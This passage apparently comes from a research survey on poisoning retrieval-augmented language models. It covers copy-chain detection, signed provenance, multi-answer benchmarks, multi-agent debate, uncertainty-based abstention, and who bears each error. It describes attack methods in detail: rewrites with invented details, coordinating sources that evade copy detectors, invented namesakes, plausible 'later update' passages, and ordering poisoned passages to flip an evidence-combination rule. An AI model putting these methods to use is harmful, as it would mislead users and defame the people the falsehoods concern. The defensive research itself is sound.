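|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite with the same four items and "New York" | 1 of 5 | 0.20 | Copy |
| Separate report with Jordan, 1998, a hospital, a doctor and an exact date | 3 of 5 | 0.60 | Separate source |
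| Rewrite with the same four items and three invented details | 3 of 7 | 0.43 | Separate source |

The score depends on which items appear in a report, not on what the report says about them. A report that a minister confirmed something and a report that the same minister denied it could therefore count as copies.

On real articles, the test worked well against machine rewrites and poorly against ordinary journalism.

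| Later report | Share marked as a copy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite by phi4 | 91% |
| Rewrite by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% |
| Rewrite by Llama 3.2 | 81% |
| Rewrite by phi4 with three or four invented details | 74% |
| Journalist's article from the same source as the earlier report | 17% |
| Independent report of the same event | 1% |

The 17% figure comes from 63 pairs of articles that the researchers had traced to a common source, such as a press release or an agency story. Journalists who rework such material usually add names and figures, so the result looks like separate reporting. Overlap in wording identified these pairs better because some of the articles kept long passages from the source. Given one derived article and one independent article, shingle overlap ranked the derived one as more likely to be a copy 90% of the time, compared with 61% to 63% for scores based on names and numbers.

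Zhao and colleagues instructed their automatic evaluator to trace where each source's support for the claim originates, using phrases such as "according to AP" as clues. Two articles count as independent only if they rest on separate interviews, measurements or datasets. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) applies a similar rule to medicine, where a follow-up report or a subgroup analysis is not independent of the original publication if both use the same trial. Such papers can contain new numbers throughout, so an entity-novelty test could easily mistake them for separate evidence.

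The test may also work less well on retrieved passages than on news articles. A false account from PoisonedRAG has only about 30 words and therefore few names or dates, so one more detail could change the result.

### Showing one report per chain

Metales and colleagues next tested whether removing copies protects a model that keeps training on the news. Another model, the judge, reads reports of a claim and decides whether the first model may learn it. The researchers inserted true and false claims into 15,084 real news articles and ran both detectors on them. The judge was then given either all the reports of a claim, up to ten, or only the earliest report in each chain. The table gives the share of claims that each judge accepted.

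| Claims | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per chain | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, spread by reprints | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| False, spread by rewrites | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| False, rewrites with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
| False, two sources that coordinate without copying | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |
| True | 51% | 49% | 34% | 24% |

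The result for reprints is too favourable because the researchers took the reprints from chains that the same detector had found earlier. The rewrites do not have this problem. The judges read only the outlet's name and the sentence with the claim, so the experiment tests the removal of copies, not how judges would handle full articles.

phi4 accepted slightly fewer true claims, while Llama 3.2's acceptance of them fell by 10 percentage points. The copies had made Llama 3.2 more likely to accept true claims as well as false ones. When the false claims came from coordinating sources, it accepted as many of them as before but fewer true ones, so the share of its accepted claims that were false rose from 23% to 30%.

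The researchers tested the Gemini models only in a simulation that linked or missed copies at the rates measured earlier. With only one report shown per chain, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 47% of copied lies, down from 63%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 65%, down from 75%. Flash already accepted most claims after a single report, so removing the other reports could not help much.

### Why counting chains is not enough

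A simpler system would do without the judge and accept any claim that two chains support. In the simulation, this rule accepted 57% of the copied lies, although the detector recognised 92% of copies. The attacker published one original and ten copies, and the lie passed if the detector missed even one copy, since that copy then looked like a second source. The probability of at least one miss is

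$$1 - 0.92^{10} = 0.57$$

The same calculation puts the attacker's chances at 8% with one copy and 81% with twenty. The rule also rejected half of the true claims, because only one chain had reported them.

The formula assumes that the detector misses each copy independently, but in practice misses tend to occur together. When phi4 produced 20 sets of ten rewrites, the entity-novelty test missed 6% of the rewrites. Independent misses at that rate would let at least one rewrite through in 46% of the sets, but this happened in only 15%. With both detectors running on the real articles, the two-chain rule accepted 1% of the lies spread by reprints, 10% of those spread by rewrites and 45% of those spread by rewrites with invented details.

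It accepted 99% of the lies from sources that coordinated without copying. Each source's article had its own names and details, and the articles shared only the false claim. The detectors merged 1.0% of pairs of these sources, about the same as the 1.2% of independent chains that they merged by mistake. Poisoned passages written from scratch have the same structure, so a better copy detector would not help.

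Other signs of a common origin lie outside the text of a single article. Metales and colleagues suggest looking at who owns each outlet, when each report appeared and which errors the reports share. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) adds that a source may have copied some items from another if its accuracy on the items they share differs markedly from its accuracy on the rest. Both this test and the comparison of shared errors require a long record of claims from each source.

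### Records of origin

An operator can instead record where each document comes from when it enters the collection. In *RAGShield*, Patil (2026) proposes this for government agencies. Each document arrives with a record of its source, the time and a hash of its content. The source signs this record with a private cryptographic key, and the system rejects new documents that lack a valid signature.

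Each source also has a trust level, from 1.0 for published law to 0.3 for public comments and 0.1 for unknown sources. By default, the system multiplies a document's similarity to the question by this level. A public comment with a similarity of 0.95 gets a score of 0.29, while an agency's own page, with a similarity of 0.70 and a trust level of 0.8, gets 0.56. An attacker can therefore no longer get a poisoned passage to the top of the ranking just by copying the user's question into it.

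Patil also argues mathematically that if a fraction p of the collection has valid signatures and the attacker cannot forge one, the attack success rate should be at most 1 − p times its level without the defence. This bound holds when every document is signed but is doubtful otherwise, because PoisonedRAG needs only five passages per question, however large the collection. If 1% of a million documents are unsigned, those 10,000 documents could include five poisoned passages for each of 2,000 questions.

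With signatures as the only defence, insiders who could sign their own false documents succeeded on 8% to 11% of questions, the same as with no defence. Patil therefore added checks on content, one of which flags a new document that is similar but not identical to an authoritative one. These checks reduced the rate to zero, but insiders who replaced an existing document still succeeded 17.5% of the time. The test used only 500 passages and simulated signatures, and its attacks succeeded at most 13% of the time even without a defence.

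Signatures help in judging agreement mainly because a system could use them to limit each publisher to one vote, as long as whoever issues the keys checks that the publishers are distinct. The record of origin has to be kept separately from the passage because, as Kawada and Kellis point out, anyone who controls the text can copy a statement of origin that appears only there.

A signature identifies the publisher of a report but does not show how the publisher learned the facts. Two newspapers can each sign the same agency story, and the system would count two votes. To count one, it would also need a record of the earlier report each article relies on. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* notes that when such links are missing, the same set of reports can be consistent with different amounts of evidence.

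## Telling poisoning apart from questions with several valid answers

Even a complete record of where each passage came from would not show whether two different answers can both be correct. Most of the defences described so far assume that a question has one correct answer, so when a question has several, they can discard a true answer along with the false ones.

In the Michael Jordan example from Wang and colleagues, one passage gives the basketball player's birth year as 1963, another gives the professor's as 1956, and a planted passage gives the player's as 1998. A fourth passage describes the player's early career without giving a birth year.

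Suppose a search returns a slightly larger set, with three passages supporting 1963, one supporting 1956 and two supporting 1998. Three simple rules would all get this case wrong.

| Rule | Answers given | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Give the most common answer | 1963 | Leaves out the professor |
| Give every answer found in at least two passages | 1963 and 1998 | Leaves out the professor and repeats the falsehood |
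| Give every answer | 1963, 1956 and 1998 | Repeats the falsehood |

No other threshold would work either. A rule that keeps every answer supported by enough passages produces the right list only if the false answer has fewer passages than each correct one. Only one passage mentions the professor, so a single poisoned passage makes the rule fail.

Details in the passages can help distinguish poisoning from a question with several valid answers when the number of passages cannot. In Wang and colleagues' worked example, the fourth passage places Jordan on a college championship team in 1982 and with the Chicago Bulls in 1984, so he cannot have been born in 1998. They treat this passage as useless because it gives no birth year.

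### AmbigDocs and RAMDocs

Lee, Ye and Choi (2024) built *AmbigDocs*, a set of questions with several valid answers, from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the people, places and things that share a name. For each name, they looked for two 100-word passages about different subjects with that name that shared a run of four to nine words, a sign that the passages covered a similar topic. They then used a language model to write a question that the two passages answer differently, and searched the articles on the other subjects with that name for more answers. The set contains 36,098 questions, with an average of 2.92 answers each. The researchers checked a sample of 100 questions by hand and found faults in about six.

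All the passages in AmbigDocs are meant to be true, so a model should never discard an answer. A complete response gives every answer and makes clear who each one is about. According to Lee and colleagues, the worst kind of response merges several answers as if they were about one person. Asked when Senator Grundy served, Llama 2 7B combined Felix Grundy and Joseph R. Grundy into one senator who served from 1929 to 1930 "and again" from 1829 to 1838.

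GPT-4 gave a complete response to about 38% of the questions, and to 58% when the prompt included two worked examples. The models were much better at finding the answer in one relevant passage at a time, so their main difficulty was keeping the namesakes apart. With ordinary search, the top five results contained only 1.2 of the relevant passages on average, so the model often lacked the passages it needed for a complete answer.

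Wang and colleagues made RAMDocs by adding false passages to such questions. It has 500 questions from AmbigDocs, each with one to three valid answers. Each answer is supported by one to three passages from a web search. For each question, they then added up to two irrelevant passages and up to two false ones, which they made by replacing the correct answer in a real passage with a plausible wrong one. On average, a question has 2.20 valid answers and 5.53 passages, of which 3.84 support a valid answer and 0.61 are false. Only about 11% of the passages are therefore false, a far lower share than in most poisoning tests.

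Under RAMDocs scoring, a response is correct only if it includes every valid answer and no answer that only false passages support. It does not have to match answers to people, so a bare "1963, 1956" would pass, although Lee and colleagues would class it as merged.

### Clustering and debate

Astute RAG, which another team published in 2024, relies on the model's parametric knowledge to resolve conflicts. The model first writes its own passages from memory. It then groups the remembered and retrieved passages that agree, separates those that conflict, and drops irrelevant ones. It can repeat this step several times. Finally, it proposes an answer from each group and picks the most reliable one, partly by how often the answer appears and how many sources confirm it. These criteria disadvantage a person who appears in only one passage. For their comparison, Wang and colleagues used a prompt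 that asked for all well-supported answers.

MADAM-RAG, their own system, gives each passage to a separate agent. All the agents run on the same language model. Each one answers the question from its own passage and explains the answer, and an aggregator, also a language model, combines the responses into a list of answers with an explanation. The agents then get this summary and may revise what they said. In round t, the response of agent i is

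$$r_i^{(t)} = L\left(q,\; d_i,\; y^{(t-1)},\; e^{(t-1)}\right)$$

where L is the language model, q the question, d_i the agent's passage, and y and e the aggregator's answer and explanation from the round before. The debate ends when no agent changes its answer, or after three rounds.

Unlike a vote, this procedure lets the only agent with a passage about the professor explain that its passage concerns a different man, which is a reason to keep 1956 however many passages give 1963. It is less help in deciding which of the two years for the basketball player is wrong. In the worked example that Wang and colleagues put in the aggregator's prompt, the explanation simply states that 1963 is correct and 1998 is an error. The aggregator still has to judge this from parametric knowledge, details in other passages or the number of agents on each side.

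The table gives the percentage of questions each system answered fully correctly. FaithEval is a set of questions with conflicting passages but only one correct answer.

| Model | Method | FaithEval | AmbigDocs | RAMDocs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | All passages in one prompt | 27.3 | 54.2 | 32.6 |
| | Astute RAG | 37.1 | 46.8 | 31.8 |
| | MADAM-RAG | 43.1 | 58.2 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | All passages in one prompt | 38.5 | 41.2 | 20.6 |
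| | Astute RAG | 44.6 | 39.8 | 20.8 |
| | MADAM-RAG | 57.7 | 52.7 | 26.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | All passages in one prompt | 21.0 | 51.5 | 25.0 |
| | Astute RAG | 34.0 | 15.0 | 13.0 |
| | MADAM-RAG | 38.5 | 63.0 | 28.0 |

With all three models, Astute RAG did better than plain prompting on FaithEval, where each question has one correct answer, and worse on AmbigDocs, where each has several. The gap on AmbigDocs was largest with GPT-4o-mini, where plain prompting scored 51.5% and Astute RAG scored 15.0%. Part of the gap may come from the prompts, because plain prompting and MADAM-RAG's aggregator were given the Jordan question as a worked example and Astute RAG was not.

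MADAM-RAG had the best score in every comparison, but on RAMDocs it beat plain prompting with Llama 3.3 by only 1.8 points, or nine questions. After three rounds, about 31% of the answers it gave on RAMDocs were still wrong, and the second and third rounds had lowered that share by only about one point.

### Uneven support and more false passages

Two smaller tests with Llama 3.3 separate the effects of popularity and falsehood. Each used 200 questions with two correct answers.

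In one test, each question had two correct answers and all the passages were true. One answer always had a single supporting passage, while the other had one, two or three. Plain prompting and Astute RAG got worse as the imbalance grew, by up to 8% for plain prompting, because the models increasingly left out the answer with less support. MADAM-RAG's performance fell less. The preference for repeated claims that attackers exploit can therefore do harm even when no passage is false.

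In the other test, each correct answer had one supporting passage, and the researchers added one, two or three passages supporting the same false answer, which raised the share of poisoned passages from 33% to 60%. The scores of plain prompting and Astute RAG both fell by 46%. MADAM-RAG's score also fell but stayed above the other two. Giving each passage its own agent worked better for keeping a correct answer that few passages supported than for rejecting a false answer that several passages supported.

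### Results from 2026

The three models in these tests date from 2024, so the best RAMDocs score of 34.4% is a poor guide to what current models can do. Newer studies have mainly used RAMDocs to examine parts of the task. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) used it to test how well models including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 remove conflicting claims from the retrieved text. Models that judged the whole set of claims at once tended to remove too much. Locating the conflicts step by step preserved more of the useful text.

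Kang, Fu and Zhao (2026), in *X-MADAM-RAG*, derived 300 Chinese and English examples from RAMDocs and tested a system that extracts an answer from each passage and then groups the answers by fixed rules. With Qwen2.5 7B, the system got 96.7% right. When the researchers removed stock phrases such as "the answer is" from the passages, it got 30.0% of a 100-example sample right, while plain prompting got 65.0%. The rest of the system made no mistakes when it was given the correct answer from each passage, so this small model's errors came from extracting the answers, before the system compared them.

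MADAM-RAG has also been unreliable on questions with a single expected answer. Korn rebuilt it with GPT-5-mini and found that, with no attack, it gave no definite answer to 41.4% of NQ questions, in most cases hedging between answers. It answered 56.6% correctly, compared with 92.0% for plain prompting with the same model. Differences between Korn's version and the original may explain part of the gap.

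However, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in a separate test in *PURPOSE*. Without an attack, MADAM-RAG with GPT-5.2 answered 36% of 100 NQ questions correctly, against 77% for plain prompting and 89% for Astute RAG. Astute RAG did best where one answer was expected, as it had against plain prompting on FaithEval. An operator who doesn't know whether the next question has one valid answer or several cannot simply pick the better system.

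### Cues in the passages

Two answers contradict each other only if the question allows just one answer and both concern the same thing, at the same time and under the same conditions. A reader model can check each of these requirements before flagging either answer as possibly false.

| What differs | Example | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The person or thing | Michael Jeffrey Jordan, basketball player, and Michael Irwin Jordan, professor | Both answers are valid |
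| The date | An older page counts 35 countries with same-sex marriage and a newer one 38 | The older answer was once right |
| The conditions | A rule that applies in one country but not in another | Each answer is valid in its own setting |
| Nothing, but several answers are possible | A film with two directors | Both answers belong in the list |
| Only the answer | The basketball player's birth in 1963 or 1998 | At least one answer is false |

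In the last case, the cues show that something is wrong but not which passage is wrong or whether anyone planted it. A typo in the birth year would produce the same cues.

The cues may also be missing, as when a 100-word passage refers to "Jordan" without a first name or a profession. The question may lack the necessary context too. In *LayerRAG-Bench* (2026), a test for company systems, the same question has different answers for the returns and legal departments. A label that records the department would solve this, as long as an attacker cannot alter the label.

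Researchers who plant false answers run into the same difficulty: unless they check those answers first, they can count a valid second answer as a successful attack. Before testing any attacks, Korn had GPT-5-mini search the web to check whether each "wrong" answer might also be right, and excluded 229 questions where it was. Another 110 questions, whose two answers partly overlapped, stayed among the 921 in the final test.

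### Whether an attacker can invent a second answer

An attacker who knows these cues can write a passage that fits one of the harmless rows. For example, the passage could describe a younger Michael Jordan, born in 1998, with his own middle name and profession. It would contradict no other passage, so a reader that follows the cues would list him as a third person. The harm would be small here, since the years for the two real men would still be right. It would be greater if the user might act on any of the listed answers. A reader could require separate evidence that the person exists, but this would exclude many real people who appear on only one page.

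RAMDocs does not cover this attack, because its false passages change an answer about something real. The closest published test involves an invented event instead of an invented person. In *PURPOSE*, the planted passage is consistent with the established facts but reports a later development that changes the answer, such as a company's chief executive stepping down. This test therefore fits the row for dates. An automatic judge scored the passages for NQ from 0 to 3 on how directly they contradicted known facts. Those from *PURPOSE* averaged 1.15, compared with 2.70 for those from PoisonedRAG.

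The researchers planted one passage per question among five retrieved ones. They counted an attack as successful if the response gave only the false answer or presented both answers as plausible. Against Astute RAG, MADAM-RAG and a third system that resolves conflicts, the new attack had the highest success rate in 35 of 45 combinations of system, model and dataset. Its success rate was on average 9.7 points higher than that of the strongest earlier attack. The table shows the two kinds of success separately for NQ.

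| Model | Astute RAG: false answer only | Astute RAG: both answers | MADAM-RAG: false answer only | MADAM-RAG: both answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58% | 3% | 39% | 25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71% | 0% | 30% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25% | 7% | 14% | 14% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 15% | 4% | 18% | 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9% | 2% | 11% | 10% |

With every model, MADAM-RAG presented both the correct answer and the invented one more often than Astute RAG did. Its design keeps a second answer whether it is valid or invented, though in these cases the user at least gets the correct answer too.

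The choice of model mattered even more than the choice of system. Astute RAG reduced the attack's success from 69% under plain prompting to 11% with GPT-5.2, but only from 82% to 71% with Llama 3.3. Wang, Zhu and colleagues did not test how often the systems accept real news of the same kind. A model that uses its parametric knowledge to reject an invented change of chief executive may also reject a real one that happened after its training. The researchers recommend checking whether a claimed update has a traceable source and a plausible date.

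### Outdated answers

An outdated answer was once true, so a reader usually needs dates to recognise it. Li, Khondaker and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested this with 568 invented facts about companies, which no model could know from training. Each question came with one document that gave the current answer, along with outdated, false and irrelevant ones. The outdated documents were marked only by their dates, and the false ones contained only slight signs of uncertainty, such as tentative wording.

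Qwen3.5 9B answered 17.8% of the questions correctly with five documents and 10.6% with ten, because the additional documents contained either wrong answers or no answer. The researchers then gave more weight to the most promising document, based on the model's estimate of whether each document contained enough information to answer the question and on how confidently the model could continue from it. Accuracy with five documents rose to 21.5%. The improvement was probably limited because outdated and false documents also contain an answer and can therefore appear sufficient. All the models tested had 14 billion parameters or fewer, and larger ones may compare dates better.

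*EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026) includes questions for which a newer company document replaces part of an older one. If the retriever returns only the older document, the retrieved text will contain no conflict, and the system will report the outdated fact.

### Keeping disagreement as uncertainty

For contested questions, choosing the best-supported answer is a mistake even when every source is honest. Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026), in *EVIDENTIALRAG*, propose a system that measures disagreement and uses it to decide how to respond. A small language model first gives each passage an evidence score for every candidate answer. If passage i has a score of e_ij for answer j and there are M candidates, the system calculates

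$$b_{ij} = \frac{e_{ij}}{S_i}, \qquad u_i = \frac{M}{S_i}, \qquad S_i = M + \sum_{j} e_{ij}$$

Here b is the belief in an answer and u is the remaining uncertainty. With two candidates, 1963 and 1998, a passage that scores 8 for 1963 and 0 for 1998 gives b = 0.8 for 1963 and u = 0.2. An irrelevant passage scores 0 for both and gives u = 1.

To combine two passages, the system calculates their conflict K, the total belief that they place on different answers. Older methods discard this conflict and rescale the rest, which can make the result look certain. EvidentialRAG transfers most of it to the uncertainty:

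$$U = u_1 u_2 + 0.6\,K$$

If one passage supports 1963 and the other 1998, each with a belief of 0.8, K is 0.64 and U is 0.42. If both support 1963, K is zero and U is 0.04. The system answers directly when U is below 0.35, describes the disagreement when U is between 0.35 and 0.65, and declines to answer when U is above 0.65.

This works well for two passages but can fail for a coordinated group. The system adds passages one at a time, and the result depends on their order with this formula. Suppose three poisoned passages say 1998 and two honest ones say 1963, all with the same scores as before. If the honest passages come first, the final uncertainty is 0.12 and the system answers 1998. If the poisoned ones come first, it is 0.34 and the system answers 1963. The system doesn't mention the disagreement in either case. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that their system treats all passages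 as equally reliable, and suggest adding information about sources.

EvidentialRAG also treats two different dates as competing claims. Unless the extracted claims record which Michael Jordan they describe, 1963 and 1956 would count as a conflict, just as 1963 and 1998 do, and the user might be told that the sources disagree when they don't.

In tests on questions with ambiguous or unreliable evidence, 34.8% of its responses contained an unsupported or contradicted statement, compared with 45.3% for Corrective RAG, an earlier system that checks retrieved passages, and 68.4% for plain prompting. It explained the disagreement appropriately in 51.2% of conflicting cases, compared with 35.2% for Corrective RAG. But it also declined to answer 39.2% of these questions, compared with 25.1% for Corrective RAG. On questions that required several facts but involved no conflict, it declined only 5.2%.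 None of these tests included an attacker who planted several agreeing passages.

### Who bears each error

When a system mistakes a valid answer for poisoning, it harms people who wanted the less common answer. Someone who asks about the professor gets the basketball player's birth year and may not notice that anything is missing. The error also affects the professor and anyone else who shares a name with a more famous person. If the system instead accepts a poisoned answer as valid, the user may believe a falsehood and repeat it, which also harms any person or company the falsehood is about.

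How cautious a system should be depends on the relative size of these costs. Suppose leaving out a valid answer costs A and repeating a false one costs B. Including an answer that is valid with probability p is then worthwhile if

$$p > \frac{B}{A+B}$$

If a falsehood is four times as harmful as an omission, the system should include only answers that are at least 80% likely to be valid. If the two are equally harmful, 50% is enough. Wang and colleagues consider falsehoods more harmful than omissions when passages conflict, and accept that a cautious system will omit some correct answers. Korn considers presenting both answers safer than giving no answer, and giving no answer safer than confidently stating a falsehood. But Korn notes that presenting both could be worse than giving no answer if users may act on either one.

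The probability p also depends on how common poisoning is in the collection. Cattan and colleagues had experts label search queries. The sources differed for 297 of these queries, and only five of those involved misinformation. A detector that caught 90% of the misinformation cases and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest would flag four or five correctly and about 29 by mistake. In a heavily poisoned collection, most of the same detector's flags could be correct.

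The operator chooses the threshold, but the resulting errors mostly harm users and the people they ask about. The operator is also more likely to hear about false claims than about omissions, because a user can recognise and report a false birth year but has no reason to complain about a professor whom the answer never mentioned.
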